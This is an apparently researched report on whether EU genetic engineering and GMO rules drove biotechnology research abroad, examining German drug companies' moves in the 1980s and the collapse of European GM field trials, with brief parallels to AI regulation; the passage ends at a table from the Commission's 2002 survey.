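# Did EU biotechnology and GMO rules push research abroad, and what does that imply for AI?

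## What would show that rules pushed research abroad?

Genetic engineering, the direct alteration of an organism's DNA, dates from the 1970s, and governments soon had to decide whether existing law was enough to control it. The United States decided in 1986 that it was, and left the new products to the agencies that already supervised food, farming and the environment. The European Community (now the European Union) passed new laws in 1990 for genetically modified organisms (GMOs), whose DNA has been altered in ways the law treats as different from ordinary breeding. Europe later added common rules for testing medicines in people, and most of its governments also limit drug prices. Over the same decades the United States became the leading country in biotechnology. Many people link that lead to Europe's rules, and European biotechnology has become a standard example in the argument that strict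 rules only send research elsewhere.

Giddings (2022), in *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy*, claims that European rules on modified seeds were so burdensome that academic laboratories gave up such work and the industry "relocated most of its assets and activities" to North and South America. Giddings is a senior fellow at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and also runs a consultancy that advises on regulatory compliance. CNAS's *Biotech Matters* (2024), a commentary from another Washington think tank, makes the same claim, but Giddings wrote that too, so it is not independent support. Neither text gives a figure for how much research moved.

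An older, official version of the claim comes with figures, but none of them measures how much research moved abroad. In March 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that large biotechnology companies had moved research and field trials out of the EU. Field trials are outdoor tests of modified plants, which developers need before they can win approval for sale. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003) reprints the announcement. Of the organisations the Commission had surveyed, 39% had cancelled GMO projects in the previous four years, as had 61% of those in the private sector. Applications for field trials in the EU had fallen by 76% since 1998, while interest in the technology kept growing outside Europe.

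Arguments about AI blur the same distinction. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, US Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill" the industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) quotes the remark while arguing against sacrificing safety rules to win a race. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, calls it a legitimate concern that overly restrictive rules could leave Europe behind or drive innovation abroad. Killing an industry, falling behind and driving work abroad are different outcomes, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

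### Relocation, cancellation, diversion and share loss

Relocation happens when a project, laboratory or trial leaves one jurisdiction and continues in another. For example, a company might close its laboratory near Cologne and have the team finish the same work in Boston.

Cancellation means that a project ends and nobody takes it up elsewhere, as when a breeder drops a modified sugar beet and no other breeder tries it.

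Diversion concerns new investment. For example, a company keeps its Cologne laboratory open but builds a second one in Boston that it would otherwise have built next door.

Share loss is a fall in a region's percentage of world activity, and it can happen even when the region's own activity does not fall. If Europe runs 400 of the world's 1,000 trials, and ten years later runs 400 of 2,000, its share has halved from 40% to 20% although it runs as many trials as before. The much-cited drop in Europe's share of clinical trials therefore does not by itself show that any trials moved abroad.

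Decisions often combine these events. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina and stopped developing crops meant only for European fields, according to Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America*.

A government that wants research jobs loses about as much when research moves abroad as when it is cancelled. But if a government regulates because the research is dangerous, the two outcomes are nearly opposite, because cancellation removes the danger and relocation puts it under another country's supervision.

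We can measure how much research a rule pushed abroad the way climate economists measure carbon leakage. The IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act to reduce them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. If a rule reduces research at home, the leakage rate is the percentage of the lost research that reappears abroad. For example, if a rule ends 100 projects at home and 30 of them reappear abroad, leakage is 30%, and the other 70 were cancelled.

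The difficulty is working out which changes happened because of a rule. Suppose 40 of the 100 projects would have ended anyway because the products had no buyers, and all 30 projects that moved did so to escape the rule. The country then lost 60 projects because of the rule, and leakage is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Growth abroad can instead make leakage look too high. If the foreign country gained 80 projects in those years, 50 of them home-grown, dividing 80 by 100 would wrongly give a leakage of 80%.

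Advocates of the strong claim in effect assert a rate near 100%, while others expect it to be close to zero. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that innovation clusters are hard to build and that one crushed by regulation typically does not just move to another country. Carbon leakage estimates can be low even where industry is free to move. The IPCC cites a 2001 model of the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission cuts, that put leakage at 10.5%, with a range of 5 to 15%. That figure does not apply to laboratories, but it shows that a real incentive to move can lead to only modest movement.

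### Rules on places and rules on products

A location-based rule, such as a permit requirement for genetics laboratories, applies to research done in a territory, wherever the product is sold. A market-access rule, such as a price limit on medicines, applies to products sold in a territory, wherever the developer made them. An invented example shows why these two kinds of rule create quite different incentives.

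Suppose a company plans one laboratory, which it can build in country A or country B for €70 million. It expects its product to earn €100 million worldwide, €20 million of it in A, so its profit is €30 million in either place. If A introduces a market-access rule that cuts earnings there to €5 million, profit falls to €15 million wherever the laboratory is, and the company gains nothing by building in B instead.

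Suppose A had instead adopted a location-based rule that adds €15 million to the cost of a laboratory there. The company would then make a profit of €15 million in A and still €30 million in B, so it would build in B. If it already had a laboratory in A, it would move only if moving cost less than €15 million. If moving cost €20 million, it would stay but build its next laboratory in B, which is diversion.

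A market-access rule can still stop research. If the laboratory had cost €90 million, the first rule would have turned a €10 million profit into a €5 million loss, and the company would not have built it in either country. Koenig and MacGarvie (2011), in *Regulatory policy and the location of bio-pharmaceutical foreign direct investment in Europe*, predict that if sales are global, price regulation in one country might affect total investment but not its location. So a market-access rule should lead to cancellations, while a location-based rule should lead to relocation and diversion.

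The legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of EU power, explained in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), relies on the same asymmetry. Capital can move elsewhere when rules become cumbersome, but consumers stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them must follow the rules where they live. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on the most capable general-purpose AI models, suggests that governments could therefore avoid "regulatory flight" by regulating the models that people in their jurisdiction can use.

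The prediction has limits. Some buyers can move. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of a hedge fund that moves its assets out of the EU because regulation has made a financial product more expensive there. Companies may also do without a small market, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, cites the UK's limited market as a reason it could be vulnerable to regulatory flight. Research may also follow customers. A plant breeder who can no longer sell in Europe has less reason to breed for European soils or keep staff close to European farmers, so a rule about sales can move laboratories too.

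Europe's GMO laws contain both kinds of rule. A developer needs a permit to run a field trial in the EU, and a separate approval to sell the crop there, wherever it is grown. A company that moves its trials to Iowa avoids the first requirement but still needs approval to sell in the EU.

### Evidence of cause

Timing is the first thing to check, because a decline in research gives some support to the claim if it began only after a rule came in, but much less if it was already under way. According to FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, the think tank Bruegel has defended the EU's digital rules by pointing out that the decline in European research and development was decades in the making. Even a sharp drop may have several causes. *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, lists a halt on approvals,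 very low public acceptance and uncertainty about the market, all of which affected companies in the same few years.

Comparison with similar countries helps to separate such causes. If research fell by 40% in a country with a new rule and by 30% in neighbours without one, the rule probably accounts for about 10 points of the fall. Koenig and MacGarvie used this method on 527 drug-industry investments in 27 European countries between 2002 and 2009, comparing countries with and without price controls and following countries that tightened theirs. But such comparisons can be unreliable. Ahlering (2004), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stringency on the Foreign Direct Investment of Global Pharmaceutical Firms*, compared 20 companies across 19 markets and found more investment where price controls were stricter, the opposite of Koenig and MacGarvie's result. Relocation can also exaggerate the difference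 between countries. If two countries each have 100 projects and 20 move from one to the other, the gap becomes 40, twice the number of projects that moved.

Comparing countries within one legal area avoids some of this. Companies in Germany and Belgium sell into the same single market under the same approval rules, so if research moves from Germany to Belgium after Germany passes a law on laboratories, that law is a plausible cause and the sales rules are not. One can also compare countries that share a law but differ in public opinion. In the Commission's 2002 opinion survey, the public in Spain and Portugal tended to support modified crops, while the public in France and Italy was on average opposed. If field trials collapsed in France but not in Spain, a directive that bound both countries would be unlikely to explain the difference.

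Companies' own statements are the fourth kind of evidence, and they need careful reading because the reasons often change in retelling. The Commission's 2003 announcement attributed the departures to public scepticism, an uncertain legal situation and doubts about future markets. Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, presented strict legislation as the cure, saying it left no basis for public fears. CORDIS ran the story under the headline *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. The announcement is evidence that companies left, but hardly evidence that rules drove them out.

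### Surveys and threats

Regulated companies have a reason to overstate how likely they are to leave, because a government that fears losing them may relax the rule. Koenig and MacGarvie ask whether drug makers' warnings are "cheap talk". In 2019 Garlich von Essen of the European Seed Association, a trade body campaigning for the EU to update its rules, forecast that breeders would otherwise have to take their gene-editing programmes out of the EU, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Plant breeders will move CRISPR gene-editing programs out of EU*. Most technology companies that threaten to leave Europe backtrack fairly quickly, in part because the largest earn about a quarter of their revenue there, according to Encompass' *Ignore the nay sayers*.

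Surveys also have problems. The 61% in the Commission's survey is the share of organisations that had cancelled at least one project, not the share of projects cancelled. Companies routinely cancel research, so without a figure for ordinary years we can't tell how unusual 61% was.

This evidence is still useful, because a project that a company never started leaves no trace in any register of trials or permits, and asking the company may be the only way to learn of it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, includes regulation among the reasons for such decisions, alongside cases where companies avoid particular regions. Warnings also sometimes come true. The campaign group GMWatch published the headline *BASF's GM division may quit Europe* (2004) eight years before the headquarters moved, although the reason it quoted was a poor business outlook.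 A statement deserves more weight when the speaker has nothing to gain from it, when it names a particular site or project, and when the company then acts on it at its own expense.

### The rules in order

The table lists the main European rules and the kind of incentive each created. Clinical trial rules count as location-based because a company may test a medicine outside Europe and still apply to sell it in Europe. National price controls on drugs are market-access rules and have no single date.

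| Year | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | German Genetic Engineering Act: permits for laboratories and factories that use modified organisms | Mainly location-based |
| 1990 | Directives 90/219 and 90/220: Community rules for GMOs in laboratories, in field trials and on sale | Both |
| 1998–2004 | Moratorium: the EU approves no new modified crops | Market-access |
| 2001 | Directive 2001/18: replaces 90/220 with stricter rules for field trials and sale | Both |
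| 2001 | Clinical Trials Directive: common rules for testing medicines in people, applied from 2004 | Location-based |
| 2014 | Clinical Trials Regulation: a single application for trials in several countries, applied from 2022 | Location-based |
| 2018 | EU Court of Justice: gene-edited organisms fall under GMO law | Both |
| 2026 | Regulation on new genomic techniques (NGT), the EU's term for gene editing and related methods: lighter rules for many edited plants | Both |

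The last of these has had no time to affect research. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the European Commission notes, the plants it covers remain under the existing GMO rules. The moratorium is the hardest to date because no statute created it. Approvals stopped in 1998, but CORDIS dates the halt from an agreement among environment ministers in 1999. The Commission measured its 76% fall in field trial applications from 1998, so the first part of that fall came before or after the moratorium began, depending on which starting year is used.

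## Did Germany's gene technology dispute drive drug companies' research out?

Germany's gene technology dispute had already lasted most of a decade when parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act, the first entry in the table. In 1988 and 1989, three of the country's largest chemical groups, Hoechst, Bayer and BASF, chose other countries for new gene technology work. The best-documented departures therefore came before the Act, which is usually blamed for them.

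### From early lead to legal vacuum

Germany entered the 1980s in a strong position. In *From Streets to Suites*, a study of how protest affected German drug makers, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) found that German companies and researchers applied for more biotechnology patents per head than the Americans did. Hoechst, based in Frankfurt, and the drug maker Boehringer Mannheim had begun to look for commercial uses of gene technology in the late 1970s. Because Germany had almost no venture capital (money for young and risky companies), it had no biotechnology start-ups, and turning the early research into products depended on a handful of large companies.

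The Green Party won its first seats in the federal parliament in 1983 and took up gene technology at about the same time. Activists compared the escape of a modified organism to a nuclear accident, since nobody could undo either, and the comparison gained force after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They also pointed to the Nazis' eugenics programmes. They did much of their work locally, and near several plants they gave residents ready-made objection forms. The company had to answer the objections before it could get its permit.

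In 1985 the Greens joined the government of Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt, and their leader Joschka Fischer became its environment minister. His ministry revoked and blocked permits for the plant where Hoechst wanted to make insulin with gene technology. A later state government restored the permits. Several lower courts ruled that authorities could not approve risky gene technology plants at all, because Germany had no law for them comparable to its law on nuclear power. In one respect this was worse for companies than a strict safety standard, because they could have met a standard by spending money but could not pass the missing law themselves.

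Parliament filled the gap in 1990 with an act that regulated gene technology but generally permitted it. Many activists thought they had lost, while industry was also unhappy and campaigned for looser rules. Weber and colleagues write that the act took effect in 1991. Kellogg Insight's summary of their research, *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011), dates the rules to 1989, which looks like a mistake. In *National Institutional Frameworks and High-Technology Innovation in Germany*, Casper (1999) writes that the old system required official authorisation for all biotechnology testing and that these restrictions ended in 1993.

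### Six companies under the same protest

Weber and colleagues followed six companies from 1980 to 1990: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, and the separate firms Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. Together they made up about 80% of the research-intensive part of the German drug industry. The researchers collected 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage, company reports and some internal documents, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists who had taken part in the events. They stopped at 1990 to see what the protest did before the federal law could have any effect. The study therefore provides little evidence about the act, but a good deal about the uncertain years before it.

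The protest did not force the companies to do anything. Their main shareholders defeated the activists' resolutions, and drugs that foreign companies had made with gene technology sold in Germany with little complaint. A company could therefore make a drug in California and sell it to German patients. The obstacles applied only to work done in Germany, so they acted like a location-based rule.

The dispute hurt companies most directly by delaying approvals. Boehringer Mannheim needed only a few months to get approval for an expansion at Penzberg in Bavaria, while BASF needed a year or two in Ludwigshafen and Hoechst four years or more in Frankfurt. One drug executive told the researchers that, as a rule of thumb, going 50% over the production budget cuts the total return on a drug by 15%, while launching a year late cuts it by 30%. By that estimate, an even chance of a one-year delay lowers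 the expected return as much as a certain 50% overrun. A company might therefore sensibly prefer a country with expensive but predictable rules to one with cheap but unpredictable ones.

The same delay mattered more to some companies' boards than to others. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF made chemicals as well as drugs, and between 1985 and 1989 chemists held 62% of the seats on BASF's executive board, against 8% for people with a medical or pharmaceutical background. At Boehringer Ingelheim, chemists held no seats and people with a medical or pharmaceutical background held 65%. A board of chemists could compare a risky biotechnology plant with a chemical product that would earn money within two or three years, and the Greens' campaign gave sceptical directors another argument against the plant. The Boehringer boards had no chemical division to invest in instead and saw biotechnology as the future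 of their only business.

Scientists felt the hostility personally. A former head of research told Weber and colleagues that German staff his company had sent to its American laboratory came back unwilling to work on biotechnology in Germany. Some of his scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them.

Location also affected approval times. The Boehringer companies had their main biotechnology plants in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, where conservative governments were secure and activists had few networks. Hoechst was in Hesse and Schering in Berlin, where governments changed and protest was strong. Federal law was the same everywhere, so state and local politics must have caused much of the difference.

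In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to place future biotechnology investments outside Germany to avoid costly approval delays and bad press. It started in France and Belgium, through its majority-owned French subsidiary, Roussel-Uclaf. Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, that year, and BASF chose the Boston area for its main future research centre. Boehringer Ingelheim and Boehringer Mannheim continued at their existing sites.

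Six companies are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, because the Boehringers had the friendlier governments, the weaker protest and the pharmaceutical boards all at once. Schering is the most useful case because its circumstances changed. It was based in Berlin, a centre of protest, and was partly a chemical company with no significant foreign subsidiaries. In the late 1980s it largely stayed out of commercial biotechnology. After a change of management in 1989 it began to sell its chemical businesses, and in 1990 it bought two American biotechnology companies. Berlin had not become friendlier in the meantime, but the new management wanted biotechnology more than the old one had.

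### BASF's choice of Worcester

At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Peter Moesta, the venture director of the new company BASF Bioresearch, described BASF's search for a site. Leff, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, covered the talk. Moesta said that "the nasty situation" in German public opinion had pushed the company out. He said the Greens, the Social Democrats and the churches were coming to agree that gene technology was about as risky as nuclear power.

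The team first thought of Strasbourg, just across the French border. It also considered the Netherlands and Japan before it turned to the United States, where BASF had factories but no research. In the autumn of 1988 it settled on the East Coast, because the time difference with California would have made it harder to work with headquarters. It then scored the eastern regions on six criteria, in descending order of importance: regulation, science, qualified staff, access to Frankfurt airport, lifestyle and the general business climate. It chose Greater Boston, and within it a biotechnology park in Worcester, 40 miles west of Cambridge.

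BASF used these scores to compare American regions with each other after it had decided to leave Germany, so regulation's first place does not show that it outweighed science in the decision to leave. Moesta said Boston's attraction was its basic research. But one advantage of the Worcester park was that it already had its permits, which spared BASF an environmental review. Living costs were also lower than in Boston, and the water and sewage lines were in place.

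BASF signed the purchase contract in February 1989, the year before parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act. Moesta nonetheless said that the hostility he had described led to the act, and that the act severely restricted research. The act came too late to have caused the move, but fear of such an act could have. A company that expected parliament to legislate, but did not know what it would decide, had reason to wait or leave because the existing law might not allow its plant and the next one might be worse.

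Moesta spoke while the parties in Bonn were negotiating a revision that would help his company, so he had a reason to stress regulation. But BASF had also spent $84 million of its own money on the building, which opened with a planned 230 employees, of whom 150 to 160 were to work in research and development, including 50 scientists. BASF employed 50,000 people in Germany at the time. Even so, BASF first considered Strasbourg, which is evidence against the view that it only wanted to be near American science. The German dispute probably explains why BASF looked abroad, and American science probably explains why it ended up near Boston.

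### Was it flight or expansion?

The economist Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, looked at where the same six companies did their work and rejected the idea of flight altogether. He found that they usually opened new foreign centres in addition to their German ones. He was replying to a campaign against the law. In April 1992 the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading research institutes, had said that the law was forcing companies to move most industrial gene technology abroad, and that winter an initiative with chemical industry funding ran advertisements making the same claim. The table shows the position as he described it.

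| Company | Gene technology in Germany | Gene technology abroad | Origin of the foreign site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Leverkusen, Wuppertal, Monheim | Berkeley and West Haven, US | Bought two American companies in 1974 and 1978 |
| Hoechst | Frankfurt, Marburg | Near Paris; later New Jersey | Bought a majority of Roussel-Uclaf in 1974; built in New Jersey in the early 1990s |
| BASF | Ludwigshafen | Worcester, US | Built a new centre |
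| Schering | Berlin | Richmond, US | Bought two American companies in 1990 |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Biberach | Vienna | Founded an institute with the American company Genentech in the late 1980s |
| Boehringer Mannheim | Penzberg | No centre of its own | Bought small stakes in two American companies in 1993 |

Dolata's best example is Bayer. In 1988 its research spokesman warned that the industry would have to put plants, and later laboratories, in neighbouring countries or the United States if Germany did not make room for gene technology. Bayer set up production in Berkeley that same year, but this moved nothing out of Germany. Bayer had owned the Berkeley site since the 1970s and made a blood-clotting protein there by conventional means. It had begun work on a gene technology version with the University of Rochester in 1980 and signed a development contract with Genentech in 1984, so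 it had little reason to start the project in Germany.

Hoechst's case is more disputed. Weber and colleagues report that its board decided in 1988 to invest abroad, but Dolata quotes the chief executive telling the press in 1989 that Germany's scientific base was a clear advantage. Both can be true, since a company that still needed a permit from Hesse had good reason to praise Germany in public. The two accounts also differ on why Hoechst's German plants stood idle. Dolata's explanation is better for Marburg, where Hoechst's subsidiary Behringwerke planned to make a drug for anaemia. That plant received its permit at the end of 1990, but a patent dispute with the American company Amgen held up production. In Frankfurt, politics delayed Hoechst's insulin plant, which began trial production in January 1993 and received full permission in mid-1994, more than eight years after Fischer took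 office.

Dolata also doubts that the rules were easier elsewhere. He quotes a 1993 report to the German parliament by the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, which found that companies had accepted considerably stricter local conditions in the United States to be near the leading research centres. Bayer's Berkeley plant was one of its cases. The report made an exception for technically simple production, which suggests that companies have less reason to keep a routine factory near a scientific centre than a research laboratory.

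None of the six companies closed its German gene technology research and continued it elsewhere, which is strong evidence against relocation. It is much weaker evidence against diversion, in which companies put new research abroad while keeping their existing laboratories open. BASF had already spent 2 million marks on a similar centre in Ludwigshafen when it chose Worcester instead. Bayer did about two-thirds of all its research in Germany in 1993, but more than half of its gene technology spending went to its American centres. Boehringer Mannheim spent roughly as much on gene technology as Bayer, but did nearly all of that work at Penzberg, in Germany.

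The French and Belgian investments are the best evidence that German conditions mattered. American science cannot explain why Hoechst expanded in those countries. Both belonged to the same European Community as Germany, so a company would have chosen them if it wanted to avoid only Hesse's politicians and Germany's courts. But Hoechst already owned a suitable subsidiary there, so the move cost it less than it would have cost a company starting from nothing.

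### Why the companies that went abroad fell behind

Moving research abroad did not solve the companies' problem. Bayer and Hoechst started early and held more biotechnology patents than most rivals, but they launched few gene technology products in the 1990s, while Schering and the two Boehringers did better. Weber and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the foreign sites themselves. Much of a biotechnology team's knowledge is unwritten practical experience, and the people who develop a drug learn from those who produce it. Bayer spread research, production and marketing across several American units. Each was responsible for its own profits, and few could take a drug all the way to market. Bayer's headquarters, which had money and experience of selling drugs, was on another continent.

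To test this, the researchers counted how often each part of a company cited patents from its other parts. They compared Bayer, Hoechst and Schering with six large American drug companies between 1980 and 2000. The German core units of Bayer and Hoechst cited their sister units' patents much less often in both decades. Schering's core unit clearly did so only in the first decade, before the company had finished becoming a pure drug company. Weber told Kellogg Insight that moving research to the United States seemed simple but created new problems, and that the companies "didn't foresee or anticipate all the consequences".

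Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Schering had its second research centre in California and still succeeded. The companies that fell behind also had large chemical businesses and divided boards, which might have slowed them at home as well. The Boehringers' success owed a good deal to American science. Dolata notes that Boehringer Mannheim made its anaemia drug under licence from the Boston company Genetics Institute, and that Boehringer Ingelheim's drug against blood clots came from Genentech. A company could therefore buy American discoveries and develop them in Germany without moving its laboratories.

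### American science, venture capital and labour law

Large companies had turned to American research before the dispute became serious. In 1981, two years before the Greens entered the federal parliament, Hoechst agreed to pay about $70 million for a new molecular biology institute at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, in return for rights to use its results. Dolata argues that German companies needed such help because they had ignored biotechnology for decades. The companies were run by organic chemists, who had made them rich and distrusted biologists' methods. Dolata sees Germany as a latecomer, while Weber and colleagues think it lost an early lead. Weber and colleagues rely on patent counts that include university scientists, whereas Dolata was judging company programmes, so German science may have been ahead while most German companies were behind.

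Casper, then at the WZB, a social science research centre in Berlin, gives three reasons why Germany had no equivalent of Genentech, all unrelated to gene technology. First, American venture capitalists recover their money by selling shares in successful companies on the stock market, but Germany had hardly any market for the shares of small technology companies. Second, joining a start-up was a career risk. German courts upheld clauses that barred scientists from similar jobs at a competitor for one to three years, and managers who left a large company in mid-career could seldom get back into another. Third, German law made it hard to pay staff in share options, which American start-ups used to compensate for long hours and uncertain prospects.

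As support, Casper compares Germany with Britain, which had a growing number of start-ups. German companies developed 67 new drugs between 1981 and 1990 and British companies only 28, yet British companies held 14.6% of the American drug market and German companies 4.6%. These figures are weak evidence about biotechnology, since by his own count only 40 drugs from biotechnology research had reached the market by 1997. The British lead in the 1980s must have come mainly from conventional drugs.

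Casper admits in a footnote that he largely ignores regulation and public hostility, which were the usual explanation for Germany's weakness. His argument is compatible with that of Weber and colleagues because the two explain different things. The lack of venture capital explains why some companies were never founded, and it would have had the same effect under any gene technology law. It cannot explain Hoechst's decision in 1988, because Hoechst had plenty of its own money. Much of Germany's lag behind the United States thus came from faster growth there, which a milder German law would not have stopped.

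### Did the boom after 1993 bring research back?

Silvia (1999) takes the opposite view in *Reversal of Fortune?*, a volume of conference papers from the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies in Washington. The volume's foreword presents Germany as a test of what regulation does to an industry. It argues that the 1990 act stunted German biotechnology and led several chemical companies to transfer research abroad, and that deregulation then produced a dramatic recovery. Its account of the transfers gets the order of events wrong for Hoechst, Bayer and BASF, but the recovery did take place. Germany had barely a handful of biotechnology start-ups at the beginning of the 1990s and several hundred by 1998.

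The number of German biotechnology companies depends on the definition. In Silvia's volume, Horst Domdey, a former Munich biochemistry professor who ran a company that promoted biotechnology there, gives 465 for mid-1998 on a broad definition, 442 of them small or medium-sized. Germany had 173 companies that did their own research and development, compared with about 1,270 in the United States, or roughly 14% as many. Domdey adds that most of the German companies were new and had little capital and few staff, and suggests dividing their number by about seven for a fair comparison. That would leave the equivalent of 25 American companies, or 2% of the American total.

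The government loosened the law and spent large sums in the same few years. In the mid-1990s it started BioRegio, a contest among regions for federal support, and federal and state governments paid for laboratories, technology parks and start-up capital. Domdey describes how a founder with one million marks from a venture capital company could borrow a second million from a federal development bank and a third from a Bavarian state bank, without giving up more shares. The founder could then apply for research grants that matched the three million marks. In 1997 Germany also opened a stock exchange for young companies, the Neuer Markt, and in 1998 parliament made share options practical.

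The timing suggests that funding, rather than the looser law, was the immediate cause of the surge in start-ups. Domdey founded his company about a year after the 1993 revision, when Munich had two venture capital companies that each made one biotechnology deal a year. By 1998 it had sixteen, and seven of them invested in biotechnology, each making up to ten deals a year. If the looser law had been enough, the number of start-ups should have risen soon after 1993, but Domdey dates the surge from 1997. The revision may still have been necessary, since investors might not have put money into laboratories that courts could close. No German region had the subsidies without the revision, so the German figures cannot show whether it was necessary.

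The new companies also did not come from drug companies moving their research back to Germany. Founders such as Domdey came from German universities and often started with work they had done there. The large groups kept their laboratories in Berkeley, Worcester and Richmond, where they had by then hired staff and built up experience. Asked whether Bayer would bring its biotechnology research back now that the law had changed, its chief executive called the idea "illusory".

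## Why did plant biotechnology research shrink in Europe, and how much of it moved?

In the 1980s, a German drug company could make a medicine abroad and still sell it at home. Breeders of genetically modified (GM) crops lost that option in 1998, when the EU stopped approving new GM crops for sale, regardless of where they came from. If rules on what can be sold mainly end research, while rules on where work can be done mainly move it, we would expect most European research on GM crops to have ended rather than moved abroad.

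### How a modified crop gets approved

Developing a GM crop takes eight to twelve years, according to *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004). Researchers first find a useful gene, insert it into a plant and grow the plant indoors. They then run field trials on small plots to check that the inserted gene stays stable and to assess any risk to people, animals or the environment.

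To run a field trial, a developer applies to the authority of the country where the plot lies, and that authority decides. Selling the crop requires a second application, on which every EU country has a say. According to Menrad (2004), *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology*, one country's authority had 90 days under the 1990 directive to reject this application or send it to the European Commission with a favourable opinion, and then any other country could object. During the 1990s at least one country objected to every application for an agricultural GMO.

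In June 1999, eight months after the last approval, the environment ministers of Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg, France and Greece agreed to suspend all approvals until the EU had a stricter law that also covered labelling and tracing. Germany and Belgium joined them in October 2001.

The ministers suspended only approvals for sale. Field trials stayed legal under the same directive as before. In 2000 a company could still apply to test a modified sugar beet near Lille, but it could not know when, or whether, it could sell the seed. Because Europe had closed its market to new modified crops but left its research rules almost unchanged, these years are unusually useful for separating the effect of market closure from the effect of research rules. The stricter Directive 2001/18 replaced the earlier directive only in October 2002, although developers had known its text since early 2001.

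### The collapse in field trials

Lheureux, then at the Commission's research centre in Seville, and Menrad, a German agricultural economist, went through each notification in the EU's register and counted 1,687 for GM plants between 1991 and 2001. The Commission took its figure of a 76% fall since 1998 from this register, which received only 61 notifications in 2001.

Newspapers and trade journals gave other percentages for the same fall. GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a reprint of a Nature Biotechnology news story, put it at 87%, from the same 254 notifications in 1998 to an estimated 33 in 2002. The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide*, a later review of the register, gave a final count of 56 for 2002, which makes the fall 78%. The review also counted 264 notifications in 1997, so applications had levelled off by 1998 and fell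 steeply only afterwards, when approvals had already stopped.

Over the same years American developers registered between 900 and 1,100 trials a year. The American and European counts are not directly comparable, because the United States required a new notification every year while a European one could cover several years. A three-year trial appeared once in the European register and three times in the American one. European notifications lasted 2.6 years on average, so Europe's 254 in 1998 correspond to roughly 660 American entries, and the gap was much smaller than it looked.

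The same conversion gives a rough check on relocation. In 2001 Europe received 193 fewer notifications than in 1998. If all of those trials had gone to the United States, the American register should have gained about 500 entries a year. Instead, the Commission's review describes an American plateau from 1998 to 2002, with a maximum of 1,141 in 2002, and a slight decline after that. Some trials may have gone to Canada, Argentina or China, and American companies may have cut their own trials just as European ones arrived, but wholesale relocation to the United States does not fit these numbers.

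Part of the European fall would probably have happened anyway. Lheureux and Menrad separate "input" traits, which help the farmer, such as resistance to a weedkiller, from "output" traits, which change the product, such as different starch in a potato. From 1995, trials of output traits declined in both Europe and the United States, which faced similar technical difficulties and similar costs of keeping the special crop apart from ordinary ones. But output traits made up only 18% of the traits that Europeans tested, so their decline can explain only a small part of the fall.

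### Italy and Spain under the same directive

The register shows a large difference between countries under the same European law. The table combines Lheureux and Menrad's figures with the Commission's later review and the average public view of GM crops in the Commission's 2002 opinion survey. The second period is about half as long as the first.

| Country | Public view of GM crops, 2002 | Notifications, 1991–2001 | Notifications, late 2002–2007 |
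|---|---|---|---|
| France | Opposed | Over 500 | 73 |
| Italy | Opposed | 272 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | In favour | 209 | 6 |
| Spain | In favour | 180 | 162 |

The annual number of trials rose from about 18 to about 31 in Spain but fell almost to zero in Italy and Britain. The EU directives alone cannot explain this difference. Public opinion is consistent with the trends in France, Italy and Spain but not in Britain, where people were on average mildly in favour.

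Unlike the other countries, Spain had a market for GM seed. The Commission had approved one insect-resistant maize in 1998, just before the halt, and Spanish farmers planted 20,000 to 25,000 hectares of it that year and 32,000 hectares in 2003. Menrad found no other EU country that grew GM crops commercially. Seed companies testing new maize in Spain were therefore working where farmers already bought GM seed. The Spanish market may not be the whole explanation, because national authorities also applied the directive differently and protesters destroyed plots in several countries.

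France, Italy and Britain together lost about 80 trial notifications a year between the two periods, while Spain gained about 13. Unless Spain's own trials would otherwise have declined, no more than about one in six of the lost trials could have moved there.

The mix of crops in European notifications also changed. Sugar beet fell from 15.6% of notifications before 2002 to 1.2% in the following years, or about five notifications in all. Oilseed rape fell from 21% to 3%, while maize doubled its share to more than half. American and Argentine farmers were already growing modified maize on a large scale, so a company could drop a European maize trial and continue the testing it was already doing overseas. That would end the European trial without moving any research abroad. Companies had fewer other places to take a sugar beet bred for northern France.

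### The 2002 survey of companies and institutes

Between February and April 2002, researchers working for the Commission sent questionnaires to European organisations that worked on GM plants, and interviewed some of them. The Commission based its 2003 announcement on the answers. Menrad, who helped write the study, reprints its table, in which 165 respondents reported whether they had cancelled any GMO project in the previous four years.

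| Type of organisation | Respondents | Had cancelled a project |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |
| All, including others | 165 | 38.8% |

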